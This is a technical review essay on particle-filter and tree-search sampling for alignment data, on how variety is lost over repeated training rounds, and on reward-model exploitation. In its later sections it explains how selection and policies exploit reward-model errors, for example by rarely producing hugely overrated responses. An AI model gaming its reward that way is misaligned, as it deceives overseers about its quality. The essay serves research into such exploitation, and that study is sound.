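Raising the temperature can produce new ideas as well as new wording, but it changes the distribution at every token. At temperature 2, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. If a sound answer needs the likelier token at 20 such points, the chance of choosing it every time falls from 12% to 0.3%. Importance weights can correct for this, but they will be very uneven.

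*Fighting Sample Degeneracy and Impoverishment in Particle Filters* (2013) calls resample-move a "principled way to jitter" particles, because the acceptance test keeps the random changes from shifting the target distribution. Paraphrasing responses and sampling at a higher temperature don't include such a test. They may still be useful to a developer who wants varied training data and doesn't need to match a particular distribution, but someone has to check the quality of the results separately.

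### Tests of resample-move on text

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a resample-move step to a particle filter for ordinary language models. After resampling, the program tries twice to replace the last block of each low-reward duplicate (512 tokens in mathematics, 64 in code). To decide whether to accept a new block, it generates short trial continuations of both versions and compares them.

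With 16 particles and the model Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 87.8% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 78.7% for a particle filter using the same reward. The simpler filter had neither the moves nor the trial continuations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moves. The main results don't include a count of distinct responses. The program replaces only the last block, so any earlier text that the copies share stays the same.

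The step also isn't a rejuvenation move in the strict sense, because it has a different target distribution from the one used to compute the weights and applies only to low-reward duplicates. It can turn a low-reward response into a high-reward one, but not the reverse. This breaks the balance between moves in the two directions and pushes the population towards higher rewards.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, though not on text, because it switched the rejuvenation moves on and off separately. The moves made estimates less variable at every rarity level tested. Without them, resampling could do harm by deleting lineages.

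No published experiment appears to have tested a resample-move step in a pipeline that produces alignment data. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues mention generating training data only as a future use. The closest case is *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), which uses Metropolis–Hastings to fine-tune a model on expert examples. It rewrites responses block by block in a chain, and has no resampled population whose variety it could restore. A test for alignment data would need to compare the moves with using the same number of tokens to generate new independent responses, and to count distinct openings as well as distinct texts.

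## What happens when the selected responses become training data?

Training a model on the responses that a search selected moves the model towards them, and the next batch comes from this changed model. A reward error can grow from one round to the next, much as small differences between weights grow inside a particle filter. Several recent studies follow models or simulated distributions through such rounds, and they reach different conclusions about what removes variety in the responses.

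### From a tree to training examples

A search tree can supply two kinds of training data. Responses that end correctly become examples for fine-tuning. Two branches from the same fork become a preference pair if one has a higher value than the other.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues built an early version of the second method in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). At each depth of the tree, their program picks one fork and pairs its highest-value next step with its lowest-value one, so a tree ten steps deep gives ten pairs. The values combine the correctness of finished responses with the model's confidence in each step. The program trains the model on these pairs with DPO, then uses the updated model to grow the next trees. With Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH.

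The values are noisy, so the method softens each label according to how often the search visited the two steps. If it visited the chosen step nine times and the rejected one three times, the training loss treats the label as 75% likely to be right. But these visits aren't independent evidence, because a step that the scorer overrates gets more visits, which makes the mistaken label look more reliable.

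The two responses in the pair at depth $t$ of such a tree share their first $t-1$ steps and differ only in the last. If all steps are equally long, eight of the ten pairs share more than half their text, and the last pair shares 90%. This overlap is useful for judging individual steps. DPO compares how much training has raised the probability of each response, and the shared steps cancel because they contribute equally to both. But only one of the ten pairs compares two openings. If the search settled on a poor opening, the other nine pairs may train the model to continue it well.

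When whole responses become fine-tuning examples, the text they share doesn't cancel out. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to produce such examples more efficiently. It keeps the trial endings that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search generates to estimate a branch's value and then discards. When a fork's success rate is very high or very low, it also stops descending the tree and branches from that point, so on easy problems it behaves much like independent sampling.

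In one test, FastMCTS wrote three responses to each problem and then added two in each of 11 further rounds, for a total of 25 responses, or 300 possible pairs. Suppose the first three responses have different first steps and the search never returns to the start to generate another. If each first step leads to nearly the same number of responses, 92 of the pairs (31%) share a first step. If all the later responses grow from one first step, 253 pairs (84%) share it, and fine-tuning on all 25 responses repeats that step 23 times.

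The extra examples still seem to help. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writing solutions to hard English-language problems, FastMCTS found 5.9 correct ones per problem, compared with 3.5 for independent sampling at slightly higher cost. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, with a limit on the number of solutions per problem:

| Limit per problem | Independent: examples | Independent: average accuracy | Tree: examples | Tree: average accuracy |
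|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,000 | 52.4% | 132,000 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 167,000 | 52.0% | 223,000 | 54.7% |
| 16 | 197,000 | 52.7% | 288,000 | 55.6% |

The number of examples can't explain the whole difference, because 132,000 examples from trees did better than 197,000 independent ones. The tree data also covered hard problems better. But the lead is less secure than it looks, because the average gives eight benchmarks equal weight, and at the largest limit about three quarters of the lead came from six problems in two small competitions. Adding preference pairs from the same trees raised the average from 55.6% to 56.6%. Li and colleagues leave the effect of repeated beginnings an open question.

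### Training rounds as resampling

Selecting responses and training on them resembles a resampling step applied to the model itself. Responses with high rewards become more common in the next batch, and the rest become rarer. Suppose each round fits the reward-tilted target exactly and takes the previous model as its base. Every round then multiplies the distribution by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ again, and after $k$ rounds

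$$p_k(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same target as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Five rounds with $\beta = 1$ select as strongly as one round with $\beta = 0.2$, although no single round looks extreme.

Errors in the reward grow in the same way. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one are equally good and equally common, but the reward model overrates the flattering one enough to double its odds in each round. The odds are 2 to 1 after one round and 32 to 1 after five, which leaves the frank answer with 3% of the probability. Zhao and colleagues' particle method avoids this kind of build-up within a response because it divides each new score by the previous one. Repeated training doesn't do this, so the same reward counts again in every round.

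The imbalance grows this fast only if the error stays the same in every round. If the error doubled or halved the odds at random in each round, the typical imbalance after five rounds would be a factor of about 4.7, because independent errors partly cancel.

It also depends on the reference model, the one that the KL penalty pulls each new model towards. If the reference is always the original model, the tilt applies only once. Developers can also use a blend, in which the current model has weight $\alpha$ and the original has weight $1-\alpha$:

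$$p_{k+1}(y) \propto p_k(y)^{\alpha}\,p_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the long run, this multiplies the original distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raised to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$. For an error that doubles the odds each round, the results are:

| Weight of the current model in the reference | Odds after five rounds | Odds in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
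| 0.5 | 3.8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 | 32 to 1 | No limit |

Real training departs from these formulas in other ways. If 16 responses are sampled for a prompt, a kind of answer that makes up 5% of the distribution will be missing from the sample 44% of the time. A particle filter would have lost it for good, but a trained model still gives it some probability and may learn it from other prompts. Fitting is also inexact, so a round can move the model more or less than the target requires. Errors tied to a particular question stop mattering when fresh prompts replace it, but a general preference for long or flattering answers affects every prompt.

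### When the model supplies its own competition

Preference training adds another source of feedback, because the current model often writes the responses that people or judges compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that raises each response's probability according to how often it beats the other candidates. When those candidates are better, the win rates of good responses differ more. For example, responses with rewards of 2 and 1 beat a response with a reward of −4 in 99.8% and 99.3% of comparisons, so the method hardly separates them. Against a response with a reward of 1.5, they win 62% and 38% of comparisons.

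Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences follow a consistent ranking and the reference always moves with the current model, all the probability eventually goes to the top-ranked response. Keeping some weight on a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the distribution can still come very close to collapsing when the updates are strong and most candidates come from the current model.

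Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Strong feedback then makes the probabilities oscillate, because whenever one response becomes common, the response that beats it gains probability.

They tested these predictions by simulating the update rule for up to 3,000 rounds, without a language model. The preferences were derived from ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, with four responses to each prompt. Across 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking, variety fell as the updates became stronger or the fixed reference became weaker. The 118 sets with cycles oscillated more under the same changes. The simulations confirm that the mathematics applies to realistic preferences, but not that a neural network would follow it closely.

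Xie and colleagues present a related result as an advantage. They prove that, in an idealised setting with one best response, training on pairs from the latest model eventually gives that response a probability of 1. A developer wants this outcome for a sum with one right answer, but for a request with many good answers it would mean losing all but one of them.

### Does selection cause the loss?

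Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, separated selection from repeated training in simulations. In each round, they fitted a simple distribution to the data and drew new samples from it. Some runs replaced the old data with the new samples, and others kept everything. Some runs also selected only the samples closest to a fixed reference. For data with two or more equally sized clusters and 300 samples per round, the spread after 200 rounds, as a fraction of the original, was:

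| Data used for training | No selection | Selection towards the reference |
|---|---|---|
| New samples only | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| All samples so far | 1.02 | 0.07 |

Without selection, keeping the old data preserved almost all of the spread, but with selection it only slowed the loss. Larger samples didn't help much either. With 500 samples per round, selection still left a spread of 0.05 when the program kept all the data.

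This selection rule is unusually narrow because it pulls everything towards one place, which a test that accepts any correct proof does not do. The results for images also depended on the data. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators for ten rounds, using reference images that covered the categories unevenly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, three standard selection methods scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On photographs of faces, the same methods scored 0.46 to 0.51, compared with 0.28 for random selection. So a biased reference does more harm when the data contain very different kinds of example.

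They also ran a small test in which the language model Llama-2-7B learned to summarise news. When the program selected summaries by comparing them with technology articles only, the model did worse on other topics than it did with random selection.

Variety can disappear even without a reward. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, fine-tuned five small models on their own text over 11 generations without selecting the better texts. In GPT-2's output, question marks became 92% rarer and passive constructions 56% rarer, while connecting words such as "however" more than doubled. A standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 10%, so it would not have revealed the loss. The sampler cut off unlikely tokens, which is itself a mild form of selection. But Liu reports that the link between how much grammar a feature needs and how fast it declines held under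 other sampling settings, including one that draws from the model's full distribution.

### Does the training data or the objective matter more?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its published stages of training. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages with different data, while the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity:

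| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think was fine-tuned on data from only two stronger models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, but used data from more sources. This broader data must have restored some variety. Preference training then removed most of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data influence when and how sharply variety falls, but that changing its final level may require a different training objective.

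The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but training had also changed their GSM8K accuracy only slightly. They answered 50 to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their high figure is therefore less surprising, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 57 to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics problems, 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, and less than 10% on the programming tasks in HumanEval. They couldn't separate correct from incorrect responses for creative writing or contested questions, which have no answer key. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

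Changing how the model answers didn't restore the lost diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models respond without first writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks and diversity barely changed. A better sampler would have the same limit, since it can only draw on what training has left in the model.

Ng and Dodgson (2026) found in *Success Can Still Fail* that the training objective can matter a great deal even when the data are identical. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had to delete unneeded files without damaging anything else. In each round, a program kept records of successful attempts and used them to train new added weights on the same original model. What the model learned could therefore reach the next round only through the data, much as later particles in a particle filter descend only from the survivors.

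They compared four objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every token equally, while the weighted version reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds unlikely. An anchor is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and either version can include one. The middle column below gives average success after six rounds in which each objective trained on the data from its own models. The last column gives the success of fresh models trained on the data from the weighted, unanchored runs:

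| Objective | Success on its own data | Success on the weighted runs' data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary with anchor | 3.0% | 51.7% |
| Weighted | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Weighted with anchor | 61.5% | 66.8% |

Models trained on the same data reached 22% under one objective and 67% under another. The source of the data also mattered, as the weighted objective with an anchor reached only 29% on data from the ordinary runs. Both versions of ordinary fine-tuning eventually stopped because their models produced too few successes to train on, even though every example they had used was a verified success.

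High success didn't guarantee variety either. In one run that had switched to the weighted, anchored objective, success rose from 80 to 187 of 200 test items in a single round, while the number of different final scripts fell from 190 to 22. A run that started from the same data and used that objective throughout still produced 179 different scripts. The pattern reversed with another starting dataset, where the run that had used the objective throughout narrowed to 9 scripts while the switched run produced 178. By then all four runs used the same objective, so it can't explain the difference. Chance may have played a part, as it does when one lineage takes over a particle population, but two pairs of runs are too few to tell.

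These studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Ng and Dodgson mainly measured success, while Qiao and colleagues measured spread and Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also compared finished models whose training differed in several ways, so their study can't isolate the effect of the data. Together, the studies suggest that selection towards a narrow reference is enough to remove variety, but that variety can also be lost without it. None of them trained a language model for several rounds on responses chosen by a learned reward model while tracking the variety of those responses, which is the case that matters most for alignment data.

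### Adding older and outside data

Keeping all earlier data is the simplest countermeasure, but its effect weakens with each round. If each round adds as many examples as the original dataset contained, the original data make up half the total after one round and a tenth after nine. This is consistent with the slow loss in Qiao and colleagues' simulations.

A fixed share of fresh samples from the original model gives more lasting protection. In the earlier example, the frank answer fell to 3% after five rounds. If 20% of every training set comes from the original model, the frank answer's share is still 19% after five rounds and never falls below about 18%. However, a fifth of the data then hasn't been selected for quality. A pipeline could first remove any of these samples that fail an outside check, such as a test of the final answer, without using the reward model again.

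Human writing can play the same role and can add kinds of response that the original model rarely produces. The human examples need to cover the range of responses the developer wants to keep, because a narrow set would also be a narrow reference.

Adding outside data won't make an unsuitable objective work. Every run in Ng and Dodgson's experiment included the same 500 fixed examples alongside up to three rounds of selected data, and two of the four objectives still failed. The anchor to the original model also worked only when combined with the weighted loss.

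Selection can use a broader reference. Qiao and colleagues combined information from ten data holders, each with a skewed set of images, without pooling the images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the variety score to 0.57 or 0.58, compared with at most 0.47 for the standard selection methods. For text, the nearest equivalent would be to select with several reward models trained on judgements from different groups of people.

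### Limiting each lineage

A limit on examples per problem, like the one in FastMCTS, stops easy problems from dominating the data but doesn't protect rare openings. In the tree with 25 responses, 23 share one opening and the other two each have their own. If all 25 are correct and a program picks five at random, all five come from the common opening 63% of the time. A limit of two examples per opening would give four examples that cover all three openings.

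A program can group openings that make the same argument, then use lineage labels to apply such a limit. If a correctness check exists, it should run before the limit, because otherwise the limit will protect bad openings along with rare ones.

The developer could limit how many preference pairs come from late in each tree and add pairs of complete responses with different openings. These added pairs are harder to learn from because the responses differ in many ways at once, but they compare different approaches, which pairs of sibling steps do not.

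### Asking for candidates that differ

All these measures work with existing responses, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the first set of candidates often lacks whole kinds of answer. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models. People differed widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. The models' English responses almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

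When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. If that chance were the same for every prompt, a developer would need about 23 independent responses to have a 60% chance of getting at least one that did. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, since one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

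To test whether this affects training, the researchers built three sets of candidate responses to the same prompts. They sampled the first independently from a single model, the second independently from 21 models, and the third from a single model given the diversity instruction, which made the responses negatively correlated. A judge model picked the response in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. Models trained on either independent set beat the originals only about as often as chance, while those trained on the negatively correlated set won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The judge that labelled the data also scored the results, so the exact win rates may be inflated, but all three sets had the same judge.

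The Community Alignment dataset uses this method on a larger scale. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response.

In particle filter terms, the instruction changes the proposal. Each response depends on the ones written before it, so the new proposal's probabilities are hard to compute, and a developer can't easily use importance weights to correct how often each kind of response appears. The developer can still use the candidates to learn which responses people prefer, but not how common each kind should be.

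A model can also lose variety over several rounds even when the candidates are varied. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular answer to a traditional one, and a reward model learns this accurately from their pooled choices. With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of the secular answer by 1.5. If the two answers start out equally likely and each round uses the previous model as its reference, the probability of the secular answer rises to 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. Avoiding this requires a fixed reference, separate reward models for different groups, or a rule that keeps more than one answer per prompt.

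## Does a more varied set of candidates make the reward model harder to exploit?

Keeping more than one answer per prompt preserves variety, but it doesn't correct the reward model. A varied set of candidates contains more good responses, but also more that the reward model overrates. If the developer picks the highest-scoring response, variety can make that choice better or worse, depending on the reward model's errors. Variety is more useful when a second judge with different weaknesses helps to choose.

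### Good sampling from a wrong target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish bad sampling from a wrong target. Resampling schemes and rejuvenation moves address only bad sampling, so they can't correct a target that is wrong because the reward model overrates some responses.

Picking the highest-scoring response favors responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average 2.50 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so each supplies half of that gain, and the winner's true quality is on average only 1.25 above the mean. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking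 in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose the 16 candidates are copies of four different responses. The winner is the best of four, and its quality and its error are each 0.73 above average. Replacing the copies with 16 different responses raises both to 1.25, so the winner is better but also more overrated.

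### Rare, large errors are worse

The trade is worth making if errors follow a bell curve, because quality keeps rising with the number of different candidates. Suppose instead that the reward model judges 99% of responses perfectly and overrates the other 1% by huge amounts. These amounts vary so much that quality hardly affects which overrated response scores highest. The winner's average quality is then:

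| Different candidates | Bell-curve errors | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

A set of four candidates includes an overrated one 4% of the time, but a set of 256 includes one 92% of the time, and the reward model ranks it first whenever it appears. With errors like these, a population that had collapsed to 16 different responses would return a better answer than one that still had 256.

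A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are not much rarer than large ones. Suppose a response scores 10 and its true quality was equally likely to be 0 or 1 before scoring. The error is then either 10 or 9. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly the better one. If errors are heavy-tailed, with likelihood falling only as the inverse cube of their size, an error of 9 is just 1.4 times as likely as one of 10. At a score of 100 the ratio is 1.03, so the score provides almost no information about quality.

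*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for best-of-N when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. As N grows, the selected response's quality approaches the maximum if errors follow a bell curve, levels off below the maximum if the likelihood of errors falls exponentially with their size, and returns to that of an average response if the tails are heavier. Even bell-curve errors can make the selected response worse than average if they vary most for bad responses, because those responses then get the most extreme scores.

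They also tested real reward models on public data, with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks that a program can grade. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. With three of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of the 32 responses was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random. Severe exploitation was therefore uncommon, but 32 candidates per prompt are too few to reveal much about an error that affects one response in 1,000.

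The KL penalty used in training doesn't solve the problem of reward model exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. It can do this by very occasionally producing a response that the reward model enormously overrates. For example, overrating one response in 1,000 by a million adds 1,000 to the average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-N is less exposed, because choosing among N candidates can move the distribution only a limited distance from the base model.

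Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, found that the scores looked light-tailed, and took this as a sign that the errors were too. One was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model. A Starling model of that size was also among the three that did worse than random selection on MBPP+, so a light-tailed distribution of scores doesn't show that the highest ones are right.

### What theory can guarantee for a particle filter

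Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, ask how closely a particle filter samples its target when the process reward is imperfect. They treat the process reward as an estimate of the average final reward that a fragment will lead to. For a response of $H$ steps and a population of $N$ particles, they prove that

$$\text{sampling error} \le \sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C\,(D+1)}{N}}$$

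The sampling error runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the filter and the target give to any set of responses. The bound rests on two conditions. The base model must already be fairly likely to write the steps that the target needs, so that no next step is more than $C$ times as likely under the target. The process reward must also be accurate on average, so that the chi-squared divergence between the ideal distribution of fragments and the one that the process reward implies is at most $D$ at every step. (Chi-squared divergence is a measure of distance that gives large ratios of probability more weight than KL divergence does.)

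For 40 steps, with $C = 2$ and a perfect process reward, the bound drops below 1 only with more than 3,200 particles, so it guarantees nothing for 16 particles. It is more useful for identifying what to improve, which is the language model's proposals and the accuracy of the process reward.

Even with a perfect process reward, an ordinary particle filter can need on the order of $\sqrt{H}$ particles because it divides each weight by the total. With one particle, the normalised weight is always 1, so the scores have no effect and the filter returns an ordinary response from the base model. In a small population, a fragment's survival also depends on which others are present. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by accepting each new step with a probability based on the ratio of its score to the previous one. They try again after a rejection, and one particle is enough if the scores are perfect.

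Golowich and colleagues prove that when the process reward can be wrong by a constant factor, any method that ignores later scores when deciding which fragments to keep needs at least on the order of $\log H / \log\log H$ particles, where $H$ is the length. This lower bound grows so slowly that it matters little in practice, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between it and the upper bound. The result still gives a reason to look ahead before deleting a fragment.

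Errors in process rewards matter more in long responses because they can multiply. Over 40 steps, an error of 10% per step can grow to a factor of 45, while an error of 2.5% per step grows to at most 2.7. This is why Zhu and Lu require the error per step to shrink as responses get longer. They also prove that a single response guided by imperfect scores can't approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy, and that adding Metropolis–Hastings steps removes that limit.

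All these theorems assume that the final reward is correct, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem with an answer key. In alignment, the final score usually comes from the reward model, so a filter that met all of their conditions would still reproduce that model's mistakes.

### Narrowing can raise accuracy

Golowich and colleagues tested their conditions on a task with a known target. A small Qwen model generated stories from one prompt, and the filter had to make them resemble responses to another prompt. Sampling error rose as either condition worsened, as the theory predicts.

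On mathematics, however, accuracy was often higher when the distribution of fragments was further from the ideal one. They estimated this distance for ten MATH500 problems after making the process reward sharper or flatter. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong fragments but also some kinds of correct solution.

Suppose half of the correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. A filter that returns only correct algebra has a sampling error of 0.5 and is right every time. A filter that uses both methods equally but gets 20% of its answers wrong has a sampling error of 0.2. The first filter is better for a problem with one right answer, but on a contested question about values, losing half of the good answers may be the failure the developer wanted to avoid. Ten problems are too few to show how common this pattern is, but they do show that a filter can be closer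 to the target and still be less accurate.

### When a beam fills with dead ends

Beam search with a process reward repeats the best-of-N problem at every step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) defines a fragment as viable if it can still lead to the right answer. It models each fragment's score as its true value plus a bounded bias and Gaussian noise. A search that keeps only one fragment fails when a non-viable fragment outscores every viable one.

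How a wider pool affects this depends on what it adds. Suppose viable fragments have a true advantage of twice the noise, and there is no bias:

| Candidates | Viable | Chance that a non-viable fragment wins |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 40% |
| 64 | 1 | 62% |
| 64 | 4 | 20% |

Adding 48 candidates halves the risk of losing the last viable fragment if three of them are viable, but raises it by half if none are. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that generating more candidates barely helped where valid ones were rare. The risk also builds up with length. At 2% per step, the chance of keeping a viable fragment through 40 steps is only 45%.

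A beam of width four loses every viable fragment only if four non-viable ones outscore them all. That would be unlikely if errors were independent. But a scorer that overrates one fragment will probably overrate its close relatives too, so a single mistake can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the set of fragments that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of fragment $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two kept fragments, from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets the size of the penalty. Take $B = 0.2$. Two nearly identical fragments that score 0.9 each are worth $1.8 - 0.4 = 1.40$. An unrelated pair that scores 0.9 and 0.8 is worth $1.7 - 0.28 = 1.42$, so the program keeps the varied pair. They prove that the penalty equals the largest total error that the kept set could have, provided that similar fragments have similar errors and $B$ correctly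 limits their size.

On MATH-500, with the same small process reward model throughout, the percentages of problems solved were:

| Language model and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

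The penalty improved on ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and added less than 1% to the running time. The average improvement of 17–35% in the abstract is a relative figure and includes two 30-problem competitions. The improvement over beam search is fairly direct evidence that variety can make a guided search less vulnerable to its scorer's errors.

A further test on 100 problems added random noise to the scores. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the penalised version lost 1.4%. The noise was independent across fragments, so this test doesn't check the assumption about shared errors that the method depends on.

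### Variety needs a second judge

Adding a second judge helps more when there are more different candidates, and doesn't help at all when all 16 are copies of one response. Suppose the developer averages the original score with one from another judge whose errors are equally large but independent. In the bell-curve example, this raises the winner's quality from 1.25 to 1.44 with 16 different candidates, and from 0.73 to 0.84 with four.

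Much of this benefit disappears if the judges make the same mistakes. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner among 16 candidates has a quality of 1.28, hardly better than with one judge. Two reward models trained on the same preference data may well both score long or flattering answers too highly.

How the scores are combined matters more when errors are rare and huge. An average is still huge if either score is, but taking the lower score protects against any response that only one judge overrates. If each judge independently overrates 1% of responses, both overrate the same response only once in 10,000, so a pool of 256 candidates includes such a response 2.5% of the time. The winner's average quality is then about 2.75, compared with 0.22 for a single judge. This makes the large, varied pool the best choice, though it was dangerous with one judge.

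Without another judge, losing variety can even prevent exploitation by accident. A filter that happens to lose all its flattering answers in an early round can't return one, however highly the reward model scores them. But it is equally likely to lose the frank answers, so this can't be relied on as a safeguard. For the same reason, a method that preserves lineages will also preserve some exploits, which is another reason the rule for the final choice matters.

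### Remedies aimed at the reward

Using several reward models is the most direct extension of the second judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) makes only a qualified claim in its title, and Gui and colleagues cite a later paper whose title adds that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is probably because adding judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. With five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's quality is 1.30, only 0.02 more than with two.

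A developer with only one reward model can select less aggressively. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal model. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $C$ measures how much more likely good responses are under the ideal model than under the base model, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. Adding candidates makes it more likely that a good response is present, but also that a response is selected because of a reward model error. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression is 0.67 for 16 candidates, falls to 0.19 for about 160, and rises to 1 for 10,000. Even an error of 0.01 could mean that the reward model is completely wrong about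 one response in 10,000, and best-of-10,000 would draw that response 63% of the time.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the target. It multiplies the base probability of each response by

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the weights average 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas the reward-tilted target uses an exponential. With $\beta = 0.1$, no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as it was under the base model, so the exploit that best-of-10,000 finds 63% of the time appears in about 0.1% of answers at most. Drawing more candidates doesn't change this limit. Huang and colleagues report that on GSM8K the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their method held steady. The best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error, which a developer rarely knows. QAlign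 also keeps $\beta$ fixed, but with the exponential target.

Soft best-of-N is a simpler method that draws one of the N candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to ranks $u$ between 0 and 1, so the size of an error no longer matters, and then make each response's probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where a higher $\lambda$ makes selection stricter. If an exploit has the highest score among 64 candidates, best-of-64 always returns it, while soft selection with $\lambda = 5$ returns it about 8% of the time. But the average selected response also falls from the 98th percentile of scores to about the 81st.

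As selection becomes stricter, true quality under best-of-N and similar methods provably changes direction at most once. This makes the best setting easy to find if the developer has true ratings for a sample of responses. In one experiment, researchers made a reward model wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. Well-tuned soft selection then gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. The researchers had built the error themselves and knew the true rewards, so the gain shows what good tuning can achieve under favourable conditions.

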